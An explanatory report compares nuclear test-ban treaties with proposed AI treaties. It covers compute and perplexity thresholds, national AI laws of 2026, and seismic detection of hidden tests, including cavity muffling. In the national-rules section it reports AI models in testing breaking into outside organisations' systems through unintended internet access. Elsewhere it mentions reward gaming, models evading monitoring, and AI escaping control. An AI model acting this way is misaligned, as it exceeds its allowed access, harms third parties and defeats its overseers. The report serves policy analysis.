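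The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on the sanctions and on how much a country gains by racing alone. If sanctions take 2 points from a country caught cheating, cheating is worth 4 − 4*p*, and a detection chance above one quarter is enough. If there are no sanctions and racing alone is worth 10 points because a lead in AI turns out to be permanent, cheating is worth 10 − 8*p*, and the chance of detection has to exceed seven eighths.

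The example also depends on detecting cheating early enough to keep the cheater from gaining an advantage. In 1961 everyone knew about the Soviet tests at once, but the United States wasn't ready to test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

Next, suppose that racing endangers the racer, for instance because its own AI may escape its control. If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and only 3 by racing, so A has no reason to cheat. But if B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing, so A's best choice depends on how likely B is to hold back. If *q* is that probability, holding back gives A 4*q* + (1 − *q*) and racing gives it 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Holding back is better when *q* is greater than one half. A treaty is one way to give each state that much confidence in the other, but similar laws in both countries, or a halt that each can see the other keeping, may also be enough.

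This works only if both governments see the danger. If government A fears losing control of its AI but government B thinks it can control its own, B will race, and A will expect that and race too.

The superpowers of 1958 were close to a prisoner's dilemma, since each expected to gain if the other skipped tests. The nuclear powers since the 1990s look more like the case where a country that races endangers itself, though the danger is that rivals would test in return.

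### National rules for AI in 2026

AI accidents have already harmed outsiders. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the models with internet access they weren't supposed to have. Hacking can cross borders, but both developers are American, so American law could have covered both cases.

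Other countries have more power over American AI than Japan had over American bombs, because AI companies want customers abroad. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. However, it can do little about a model that its developer keeps out of the EU, and it exempts military uses.

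U.S. states acted on AI safety before Congress did. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. These laws mainly require transparency, and California's does not ban the training of any model.

The federal government has shown that it can act much faster. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from going abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on July 1. An analysis in *Lawfare* in October called the result a licensing system in practice. So the American government doesn't need a treaty to stop an American model. But export controls don't give it the same power over a model that a Chinese company trains in China,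 and officials can drop an improvised rule as quickly as they made it.

Other American measures are voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Companies have also paused on their own. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during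 the delay, and its competitors haven't stopped, so this pause has some of the weaknesses of the 1958 moratorium.

Amodei wants Congress to go further. Under the legislation he outlined in November, developers would have to assess their models' risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. If only American companies had to wait, the United States would lose two or three months of its lead each time, a smaller version of the drop from 2 to 1.

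### Who wants a treaty and who doesn't

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, wants governments to ban superintelligence worldwide. Its founder argues for starting with agreements between pairs of countries (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). A coalition of strong countries would ban superintelligence at home and use its control over advanced chips to stop everyone else. Miotti rejects a global regulator.

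Lord Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, asked the British government in January to propose an international moratorium. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, records that he cited the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the ban on chemical weapons as agreements that states reached in equally bad times. Hunt also made a case for national leadership. In the 1980s, a British committee proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos after 14 days, when nobody could yet keep one alive for more than two. The rule helped to set a standard for the rest of the world. This example gives some support for acting early, but it is little evidence of how rival countries would behave, because no country expected longer embryo experiments to help it win a war.

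*Hansard* also records objections from Lord Markham, a Conservative, who said that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear program and that whoever built it first would probably take everything. He feared that a one-sided moratorium would leave its development to North Korea or al-Qaeda. His claim about hiding is doubtful as long as frontier training needs huge data centers, and his argument is stronger against a British or Western halt than against a treaty. In the example above, a very large prize for racing alone makes national restraint hopeless and an agreement with good inspections more necessary, though harder to get.

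Supporters of a ban tend to describe an AI race as dangerous even to the countries racing. A commentary for RUSI, a British defense institute, says that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree. If that is right, and governments believe it, they need less inspection than they would in a prisoner's dilemma. Miotti's plan for deterrence and pressure over chips suggests that ControlAI doesn't count on every government believing it.

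Some people who take the danger seriously prefer domestic rules for practical reasons. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Trump was president, and wanted Britain to make companies report what they were doing. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, still needed companies' consent to access their models, and he asked the government to consider making that access compulsory.

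The British government favors lighter rules. It leaves most AI to existing regulators, who act at the point of use, and works with other countries on testing, according to its September answer to a question in the Lords (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). This approach probably suits a medical device that uses AI, but it would have done little about the break-ins of 2026, because the models involved were still in testing. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had similarly objected in January that once a system is more capable than its regulators, it is too late to regulate how people use it.

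The Trump administration has mostly resisted binding AI rules, whether national or international. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN in September he wanted no part of international AI regulation. He has also resisted sweeping oversight at home. Two narrower bills in Congress have bipartisan support. One would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, and the other would require independent audits.

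### Treaties work through national laws

A treaty on nuclear tests or AI still needs national laws. The CTBT obliges each member to prohibit nuclear explosions by people and companies under its control. In March 1998, Britain passed a law against causing nuclear explosions, and it ratified the treaty the following month. An AI treaty would depend on such laws even more, because companies do most AI training.

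The two bills to ban superintelligence start with national law and work toward a treaty. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British one on September 8, 2026. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from May, would make developing superintelligence a crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. But activities carried out wholly abroad would not be an offense. Parliament cannot order other countries to agree to a ban, so the draft would require the government to seek a worldwide one, hold a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months and report to Parliament each year.

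More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to pursue an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government refused to back the bill. Burnham has since indicated that he wants international principles first and a British AI law later.

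Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill two weeks after Sobel's. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere (Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). It was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

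Britain would risk little by banning superintelligence first, but its ban would have little effect unless other countries followed. An American ban would immediately bind several of the leading developers, but the United States would lose its lead if China carried on. Congress had a similar worry about Russia in 1992, so it provided that the ban on nuclear testing would lapse if another country tested. An AI law could include a similar condition if the government could tell when a rival was developing superintelligence.

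## Choosing what to prohibit

A law or treaty against developing superintelligence has to specify which actions it forbids. The nuclear powers faced a similar problem in the 1950s. They could have tried to ban the weapons themselves, or the production of uranium and plutonium for them, but they ended up banning nuclear explosions.

### Why negotiators chose tests

The American and Soviet plans of 1946 targeted the bomb itself, and neither was adopted. For most of the 1950s, Western governments would accept a halt to testing only as part of a wider disarmament deal. The United States and Britain dropped that condition in January 1959, after test-ban talks had begun.

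A rule about nuclear tests is much easier to write than one about stockpiles. A test happens at a particular time and place, and instruments in other countries can often detect it. A warhead in storage is very hard to detect from outside, so checking a ban on possession would have meant letting inspectors search any building large enough to hold one. Because designers of advanced warheads relied on tests, a test ban could also slow the development of new weapons without requiring countries to give up the ones they already had.

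This made a ban acceptable to the nuclear powers but limited what it could achieve. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide rose from a little over 30,000 in 1963 to about 70,000 in 1986.

### What the three treaties prohibit

In Article I of the PTBT, each party promises "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. The article covers explosions for any purpose, so a government can't exempt a test by calling it peaceful. The parties also promise not to help anyone else carry out such explosions. The treaty set no limit on the size or number of underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes.

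The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit took effect only on March 31, 1976, almost two years after the signing. The United States used the interval to explode several devices that outside experts put at 500 kilotons or more. Even after that date, designers could test the fission stage that sets off a hydrogen bomb at full power, because its explosion is far smaller than 150 kilotons, and they could test the rest of the bomb at reduced power.

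The 1974 treaty also exempted peaceful explosions, which the Soviet Union used for jobs such as digging reservoirs and sealing runaway gas wells. Because these explosions can also provide information useful for weapons design, the two governments signed a companion treaty in 1976 that applied the same 150-kiloton limit to individual peaceful explosions.

Article I of the CTBT removed these distinctions of place, size and purpose. China had wanted an exception for peaceful explosions and settled for a clause that lets a later conference reconsider the matter, though only by consensus. The treaty still permits computer simulations and subcritical experiments, in which scientists use chemical explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. India complained that this let the established nuclear powers keep improving their weapons in the laboratory, and gave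 it as one reason for refusing to sign.

### Testing after 1963

The Arms Control Association's tally shows where the tests went. Its atmospheric column includes the few tests under water and in space.

| Year | Atmospheric | Underground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 59 | 12 | 71 |
| 1962 | 117 | 61 | 178 |
| 1963 | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| 1964 | 1 | 59 | 60 |
| 1966 | 9 | 67 | 76 |
| 1968 | 6 | 73 | 79 |

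France and China carried out all the atmospheric tests from 1964 on. The total number of tests per year never returned to its peak in 1962, an exceptional year in which both superpowers tested as fast as they could. But by 1968 the nuclear powers were testing more often than in 1957, before the moratorium. About 70 percent of all nuclear tests came after the PTBT.

The treaty did much better against fallout. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from weapons tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and has since fallen some 95 percent, to about 0.005. Natural sources give people about 2.4 millisieverts a year. Atmospheric carbon-14, which the tests had nearly doubled in the Northern Hemisphere, began falling in the mid-1960s as the oceans and plants absorbed it. These declines were possible only because the two biggest testers had stopped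 testing in the atmosphere.

The PTBT largely removed the harm that had frightened the public, but it did not stop the arms race. It probably also made a complete ban less urgent, because parents no longer had to worry so much about strontium in milk. Governments took another 33 years to agree on the text of a complete ban.

### The dispute over zero yield

The CTBT does not define a nuclear explosion. Early in the negotiations, the nuclear powers wanted to keep the right to conduct very small ones. The United States proposed allowing yields of up to about four pounds of TNT, and Russia wanted about ten tons. In August 1995, France and the United States both backed a ban with no minimum, the "zero-yield" standard. American negotiators decided against a technical definition because they thought it would cause more problems than it solved.

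In May 2019 Robert Ashley, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said Russia was probably not keeping to that standard. When questioned, Ashley would say only that Russia was able to carry out such tests. Two weeks later the agency said Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield. A State Department report in 2020 repeated the charge and expressed concern about activity at Lop Nur, China's test site. In February 2026 an American official told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a test on June 22, 2020 and tried to hide it. Russia and China deny the accusations, and the United States has published little of its evidence.

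Russian officials told their own parliament in 2000 that the treaty rules out even tiny releases of fission energy, so the United States is accusing Russia of cheating rather than of interpreting the treaty differently. Explosions this small can help a country check that its existing warheads are safe and reliable, but they are much less useful for designing a new hydrogen bomb.

A limit of zero is the simplest to state, and it gives no country permission to run small tests. But instruments can't reliably detect the smallest violations. A limit of, say, one kiloton would be easier to check, though it would make every smaller test legal. The negotiators chose zero, and one drawback is that nobody outside the governments concerned can settle the accusations behind President Trump's talk of testing "on an equal basis."

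### What an AI treaty could prohibit

An AI treaty could ban certain uses, such as letting a model decide to launch nuclear weapons. Governments might agree to such a ban fairly easily because they would give up little. But, like Britain's focus on the point of use, the ban would do nothing about a model that causes harm during testing.

Negotiators could instead target **capabilities**, for instance by banning models that can help a beginner make a biological weapon. This is closer to what people fear, but such abilities are hard to measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, reports that changing the wording of a test can alter a model's score significantly. Nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance either. Results are also hard to interpret, because a model that passes a biology test isn't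 necessarily dangerous, though one that fails is probably little help to a terrorist. Righetti, whom the review cites, therefore suggests designing experiments whose results would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help.

Capability tests also come late. Testers need a trained model to work on, and by then someone could have stolen or copied it.

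Another candidate is **automated AI research**, the use of AI to develop better AI, because it could speed up every other kind of progress. *AI #179 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that more than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter asking the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats limits on such research, or on compute, as the most representative proposals for slowing AI down.

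Automated AI research has no clear starting event comparable to a nuclear explosion. A programmer who accepts one line of code from an AI assistant is using AI to do AI research, and so is a company that has a thousand agents running experiments overnight. A treaty could address this by regulating a single step, such as a developer's first use of a new model to help build the next one. That step happens on a specific date, although outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

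A treaty could also ban **superintelligence as such**. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposes such a ban. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, and inspectors could not tell from the definition alone what to look for. The CTBT could leave "nuclear explosion" undefined because governments mostly recognize one and argue only about very small ones, but they would argue about even the central case of superintelligence.

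MIRI avoids this problem by also limiting training compute. Under the treaty, a developer that exceeds the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever it says the model is for.

### Where the drafts draw the line

The limits in MIRI's *Article IV* would work as follows.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer's government reports the run in advance, submits the code and gives supervised access to the data; a new international agency may monitor the run and order a pause |
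| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The last rule also covers any model that existed before the treaty, so developers couldn't take today's best model and keep improving it under the looser limit. The agency could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles if two-thirds of its governing council agreed.

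This treaty would be drastic, since an outside estimate puts GPT-4's training compute at about twenty times the 10²⁴ limit, and nobody could legally train an equivalent model in the same way. But Article IV leaves existing models alone, much as the test bans did existing warheads. MIRI calls its numbers guesses that need further study.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a more permissive "conditional AI safety treaty." Developers could continue above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine their models, their security against theft and how they run their companies. An international network of government AI safety institutes would supervise this and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. MIRI presumes that a large run is dangerous, whereas this treaty would let it proceed if the audits go well. Companies could accept this more easily, but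 it depends on the capability tests that the same review describes as immature.

The proposals reviewed start regulating at thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some add higher limits. One would allow only an international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. National rules have mostly started higher. The EU's law presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, and California's applies to developers that exceed 10²⁶. The national rules mostly impose duties such as testing and reporting, which helps explain why governments could set the thresholds so high.

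### How a compute threshold wears away

A kiloton is the same amount of energy in every decade, so the 1974 limit never needed updating. A FLOP is also always one operation, but developers keep finding ways to get more out of each one. If efficiency improves by a factor *r* every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ after *t* years. It falls to 10²⁴, a hundredth of the original amount, when *r*ᵗ = 100, that is, after

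*t* = ln 100 / ln *r* years.

If efficiency triples every year, a model that was a hundred times over MIRI's limit would be just within it after about 4.2 years.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in 4.4 years. The plausible range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the fall could take anywhere from under 3 years to almost 8. The estimate is based on models built before AI did much AI research. If efficiency now tripled every six months, the fall would take only 2.1 years.

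Algorithmic progress has probably sped up. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the models it released this year, including some that advanced the frontier. Much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, and McCandlish expects that AI may speed this up further, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He said that a rule relying on 10²⁶ alone had missed the Hugging Face incident. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, which it expects to cover more of its own models.

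In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute. Such plans assume that a group with only a small, unwatched cluster of chips can't train anything dangerous. Some even assume that researchers could safely publish better algorithms, because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. The disclosure suggests that the assumption about small clusters will fail sooner than people thought, though it doesn't show that it already has. The disclosure covers most of the year's models, and the largest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Even 10²⁵ FLOP takes a great many chips.

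One response is to keep lowering the threshold. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, some call for annual reviews and others for reviews every couple of months. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds between annual reviews, but by only about 17 percent in two months. Who may change the threshold therefore matters nearly as much as where it is set. The other response is to slow algorithmic progress. MIRI's draft would do this by restricting some AI research, which is a much greater imposition on a free society than limiting data centers.

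### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI has proposed measuring something other than compute. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommends perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen in training. A token is a word or a piece of one. If the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens, also called its loss, is

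*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*.

On a test of how well models predict OpenAI's own code, where lower scores are better, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. This means it gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent, on a geometric average. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. When OpenAI reached about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47 percent, its models began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

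Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will pass until they reach a stated goal in understanding and monitoring AI. One such goal might be to replace today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30, saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

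Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on perplexity would account for more efficient ways to train a model on text, because these lower the model's loss, and therefore its perplexity, for the same amount of compute. An employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a better measure than compute alone for this reason, in comments quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Developers can also track the loss during training and stop before the model crosses the limit.

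Pachocki admits that perplexity has several weaknesses. Developers use different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and a tiny improvement near it might bring a large jump in ability. Perplexity also doesn't measure progress made after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, focused on this gap in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as writing code and a program rewards its successes. This can make the model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

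IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also fears that developers could respond to the limit by gaming the measure or relying even more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing what people want. Kaplan prefers a mix of policies that includes capability tests on finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, outside auditors working within the companies, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. Still, Kaplan concedes one of Pachocki's points, that models with stronger pretraining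 can do more of their reasoning internally, where nobody can read it.

A count of all training compute includes reinforcement learning but does not reflect gains in efficiency, while perplexity reflects more efficient pretraining but not reinforcement learning. A treaty that used both measures would be harder to get around, though neither would capture gains from more efficient reinforcement learning.

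### What would "moving underground" mean for AI?

After 1963 the superpowers obeyed the treaty and got most of what they wanted from tests it allowed. AI developers would likewise pursue whatever an agreement still allowed, and a limit on pretraining alone would allow a lot. According to thezvi, OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If governments had frozen pretraining at GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress up to late 2025.

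A rule about releasing models resembles the PTBT even more closely. ChinaTalk points out that requiring American companies to hold new models back for longer safety tests wouldn't slow the growth of their capabilities. The public would see fewer new models while developers kept building stronger ones and using them internally.

A rule that covered only the release of AI models would protect people less well than the PTBT did. Rock contains most of the fallout from an underground test, so the PTBT protected people even though testing continued. Keeping a model inside a company protects outsiders only if the model stays there, and the Hugging Face break-in came from models that OpenAI hadn't released. A rule on releases would still prevent some misuse by customers, but a treaty meant to prevent loss of control would also have to cover training and internal use.

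### Agreeing on the aim before the text

Skeptics often say that an AI treaty is premature because there are so many candidate prohibitions that nobody knows what it would contain. Supporters reply that negotiations rarely start with a finished text. Governments seeking a trade agreement, for example, first decide that they want freer trade and then spend years negotiating the exceptions. On this view, states need to agree early that nobody should build AI they can't control, but can leave the thresholds to negotiators and later revisions.

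The same supporters cite the pandemic agreement as a warning. Governments called for one in 2021 without deciding what it should achieve, and the text they adopted four years later contains few firm commitments.

The American, British and Soviet negotiators who met from 1958 said they wanted a complete nuclear test ban. They couldn't agree on inspections, so in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty they banned the tests they could monitor and included in the preamble the larger aim of ending all nuclear weapon tests "for all time." The shared aim helped them reach a partial deal and gave later governments a goal to return to. The treaty committed its parties to keep negotiating toward a full ban, as did the Threshold Test Ban Treaty eleven years later, but neither set a deadline.

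## How a nuclear test ban is checked

Instruments in other countries can easily detect a large nuclear explosion in the open air. Underground tests are harder to recognize because they shake the ground much as earthquakes do. American, British and Soviet negotiators argued over this problem from 1958 to 1963, often using estimates that turned out to be badly wrong.

### How seismologists recognize a test

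A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a flash, a burst of radio waves, a pressure wave and radioactive debris that drifts with the wind. Sound carries so well under water that instruments can detect even small explosions in the ocean 10,000 kilometers away, according to *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the early talks by the CIA scientist Scoville. Rock can contain almost all of these signals from a deep underground explosion, but seismic waves still escape and travel through the whole Earth.

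A seismometer records tiny movements of the ground. Wind, ocean waves and traffic constantly move the ground, so analysts first have to pick out a signal from this noise. One method is to combine recordings from many seismometers spread over a few kilometers. A real signal reaches the seismometers in a predictable order, while much of the noise is random and cancels out.

Next, analysts have to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. This is hard because about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as those from Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American test in 1957 and the first fully contained underground nuclear explosion. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that nobody had detected Rainier more than 250 miles (about 400 kilometers) away. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 kilometers because of a recording made in Alaska. But Richards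 and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that the Alaskan instrument recorded many signals of similar size that day.

Seismologists locate an event mostly by using P-waves, the fastest seismic waves, which move through rock much as sound moves through air and reach nearby stations first. The unknowns are latitude, longitude, depth and time, so analysts need at least four arrival times. They adjust their estimate until the predicted times match the recorded ones. Waves travel faster through some regions than others, which can cause large errors. In 1961 the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device about 350 meters down in New Mexico salt. Analysis of the seismic data gave a depth of about 130 kilometers, where only an earthquake could have occurred. Seismologists can correct for differences in wave speed if they have studied events at known places in the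 same region.

Location alone rules out most earthquakes. Nobody can put a bomb 30 kilometers underground, and an explosion under the sea floor would probably also send sound through the water. Richards and Zavales cite research showing that depth and distance from land identify about 90 percent of events of magnitude 4.5 or more as earthquakes. (Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which an increase of one means waves ten times as large.)

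For the remaining events, seismologists compare P-waves with the slower waves that travel along the Earth's surface. An explosion pushes outward from a small area in a fraction of a second. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, which produces much stronger surface waves. In Nevada, surface waves from earthquakes were on average more than six times as large as those from explosions with the same P-wave magnitude.

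This comparison can show that an event was an explosion but not that it was nuclear, because a large chemical explosion produces similar waves. Only radioactive material can prove that the explosion was nuclear. Fission produces radioactive xenon, a gas that reacts with almost nothing and can seep through cracks in the rock. Detectors downwind may pick it up days or weeks later.

### The Geneva experts of 1958

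Seismologists discovered the surface-wave method too late for the first negotiations. When Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts in April 1958, Khrushchev at first refused because he considered a test ban a political matter. He agreed a month later, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21. The Americans wanted to find out whether a ban was feasible and sent only three junior diplomats as observers, but the Soviets saw the meeting as a first step toward a treaty and included a senior diplomat in their delegation.

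The experts quickly agreed on how to detect explosions in the air and the oceans. For underground tests, they had seismic data from only one nuclear explosion, Rainier, and one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so the first movement should be upward at every station, while an earthquake should produce a downward first movement at some of them. Western scientists noted that someone could reverse the recording by swapping a few wires, so they did not want to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

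The number of stations depended on how small a test the network had to identify. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of one-kiloton events would take about 650 stations. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and about 10 ships, which would identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Scoville says each post might need about 30 specialists, or roughly 5,000 people in all.

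Both sides accepted Penney's plan. It would leave perhaps 20 to 100 unexplained events of at least five kilotons a year, and inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. They would look for recent tunnels, roads and instruments, and might need to drill hundreds of feet to find radioactive rock. The experts could not agree on who should order these visits. The West wanted to inspect every suspicious event, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

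The Soviets made concessions in Geneva. They disliked using aircraft to sample debris, probably because they feared spying, but eventually agreed to carry foreign observers on their own planes. Scoville took this as strong evidence that they wanted a deal. Edward Teller, a physicist who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, thought the Americans had been outmaneuvered. The experts had not discussed deliberate cheating, and Teller compared the problem to catching bootleggers, who have the advantage over the police.

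### New data and the big hole

The agreement began to break down within five months. In October 1958, the United States had conducted eight underground tests in Nevada, the Hardtack II series, and two of them produced useful seismic data. On January 5, 1959, the chief American negotiator told the Soviets that the tests had changed the calculations. Earthquakes equal in size to an explosion of any given yield seemed to be 10 to 15 times as common as the experts had thought. Penney's network would therefore identify 90 percent of events only down to about 20 kilotons, not five.

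Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that every year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the real number was about zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes occur and underestimated how well a network would detect small ones. His formula for converting magnitude into yield was also wrong for the main Soviet test site, where explosions produce unusually strong waves.

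The Soviets refused to consider the new data because the seismometers weren't the type that the experts had specified. That objection was weak, but they had stronger ones. Fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded the two explosions were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The Americans also included readings from 1,000 to 2,000 kilometers away, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves, which made the explosions look smaller than they were.

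Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, suggested that a country could make a nuclear test harder to detect by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. A bomb in solid rock crushes its surroundings and sends out strong seismic waves, but in the middle of a large enough cavity, the explosion pushes on the walls more gently and the rock springs back without breaking. Latter calculated that this could make the seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. Hans Bethe, who presented the theory in Geneva with Latter, later recalled that the Soviets seemed stunned that anyone thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. They conceded the theory but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice.

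An American panel soon estimated that the signal would likely be only about ten times weaker, depending on the rock. Small chemical explosions in 1960 supported the basic idea but suggested a reduction of less than 300 times. The best evidence came in 1966, when the United States exploded a 380-ton nuclear device in a cavity that an earlier test had left in Mississippi salt. The signal was roughly 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt.

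Muffling therefore works, but it isn't easy. By a common rule of thumb, muffling a one-kiloton explosion takes a cavity about 50 meters across, deep in salt. A cheater would have to dig it in secret, dispose of the salt and prevent radioactive gas from leaking. American engineers, who didn't need to work in secret, planned in 1962 to spend $3.2 million and a year on a cavity for a 100-ton explosion. By 1965 they had spent more than that and hadn't started building it.

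### From magnitude to yield

A formula from 1992, which Richards and Zavales quote, shows how much muffling matters. For the Balapan area of the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, it gives

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*,

where *m* is the magnitude of the P-waves and *Y* is the yield in kilotons.

| Explosion | Calculation | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 + 0.75 × 0 | 4.45 |
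| 150 kilotons | 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18 | 6.08 |
| 1 kiloton, muffled to look like 1/70 kiloton | 4.45 − 0.75 × 1.85 | 3.07 |

The last line assumes that the muffled bomb looks like an ordinary explosion with a seventieth of the yield, about 14 tons. If muffling instead makes the waves 70 times smaller, the magnitude falls by log₁₀ 70, or 1.85, to 2.60. Both results are rough, because seismologists fitted the formula to much larger explosions.

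About 7,500 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4, and the number grows roughly tenfold with each one-point drop in magnitude. Monitors would have to distinguish an ordinary one-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk from a few thousand earthquakes worldwide each year, and a muffled one from tens of thousands.

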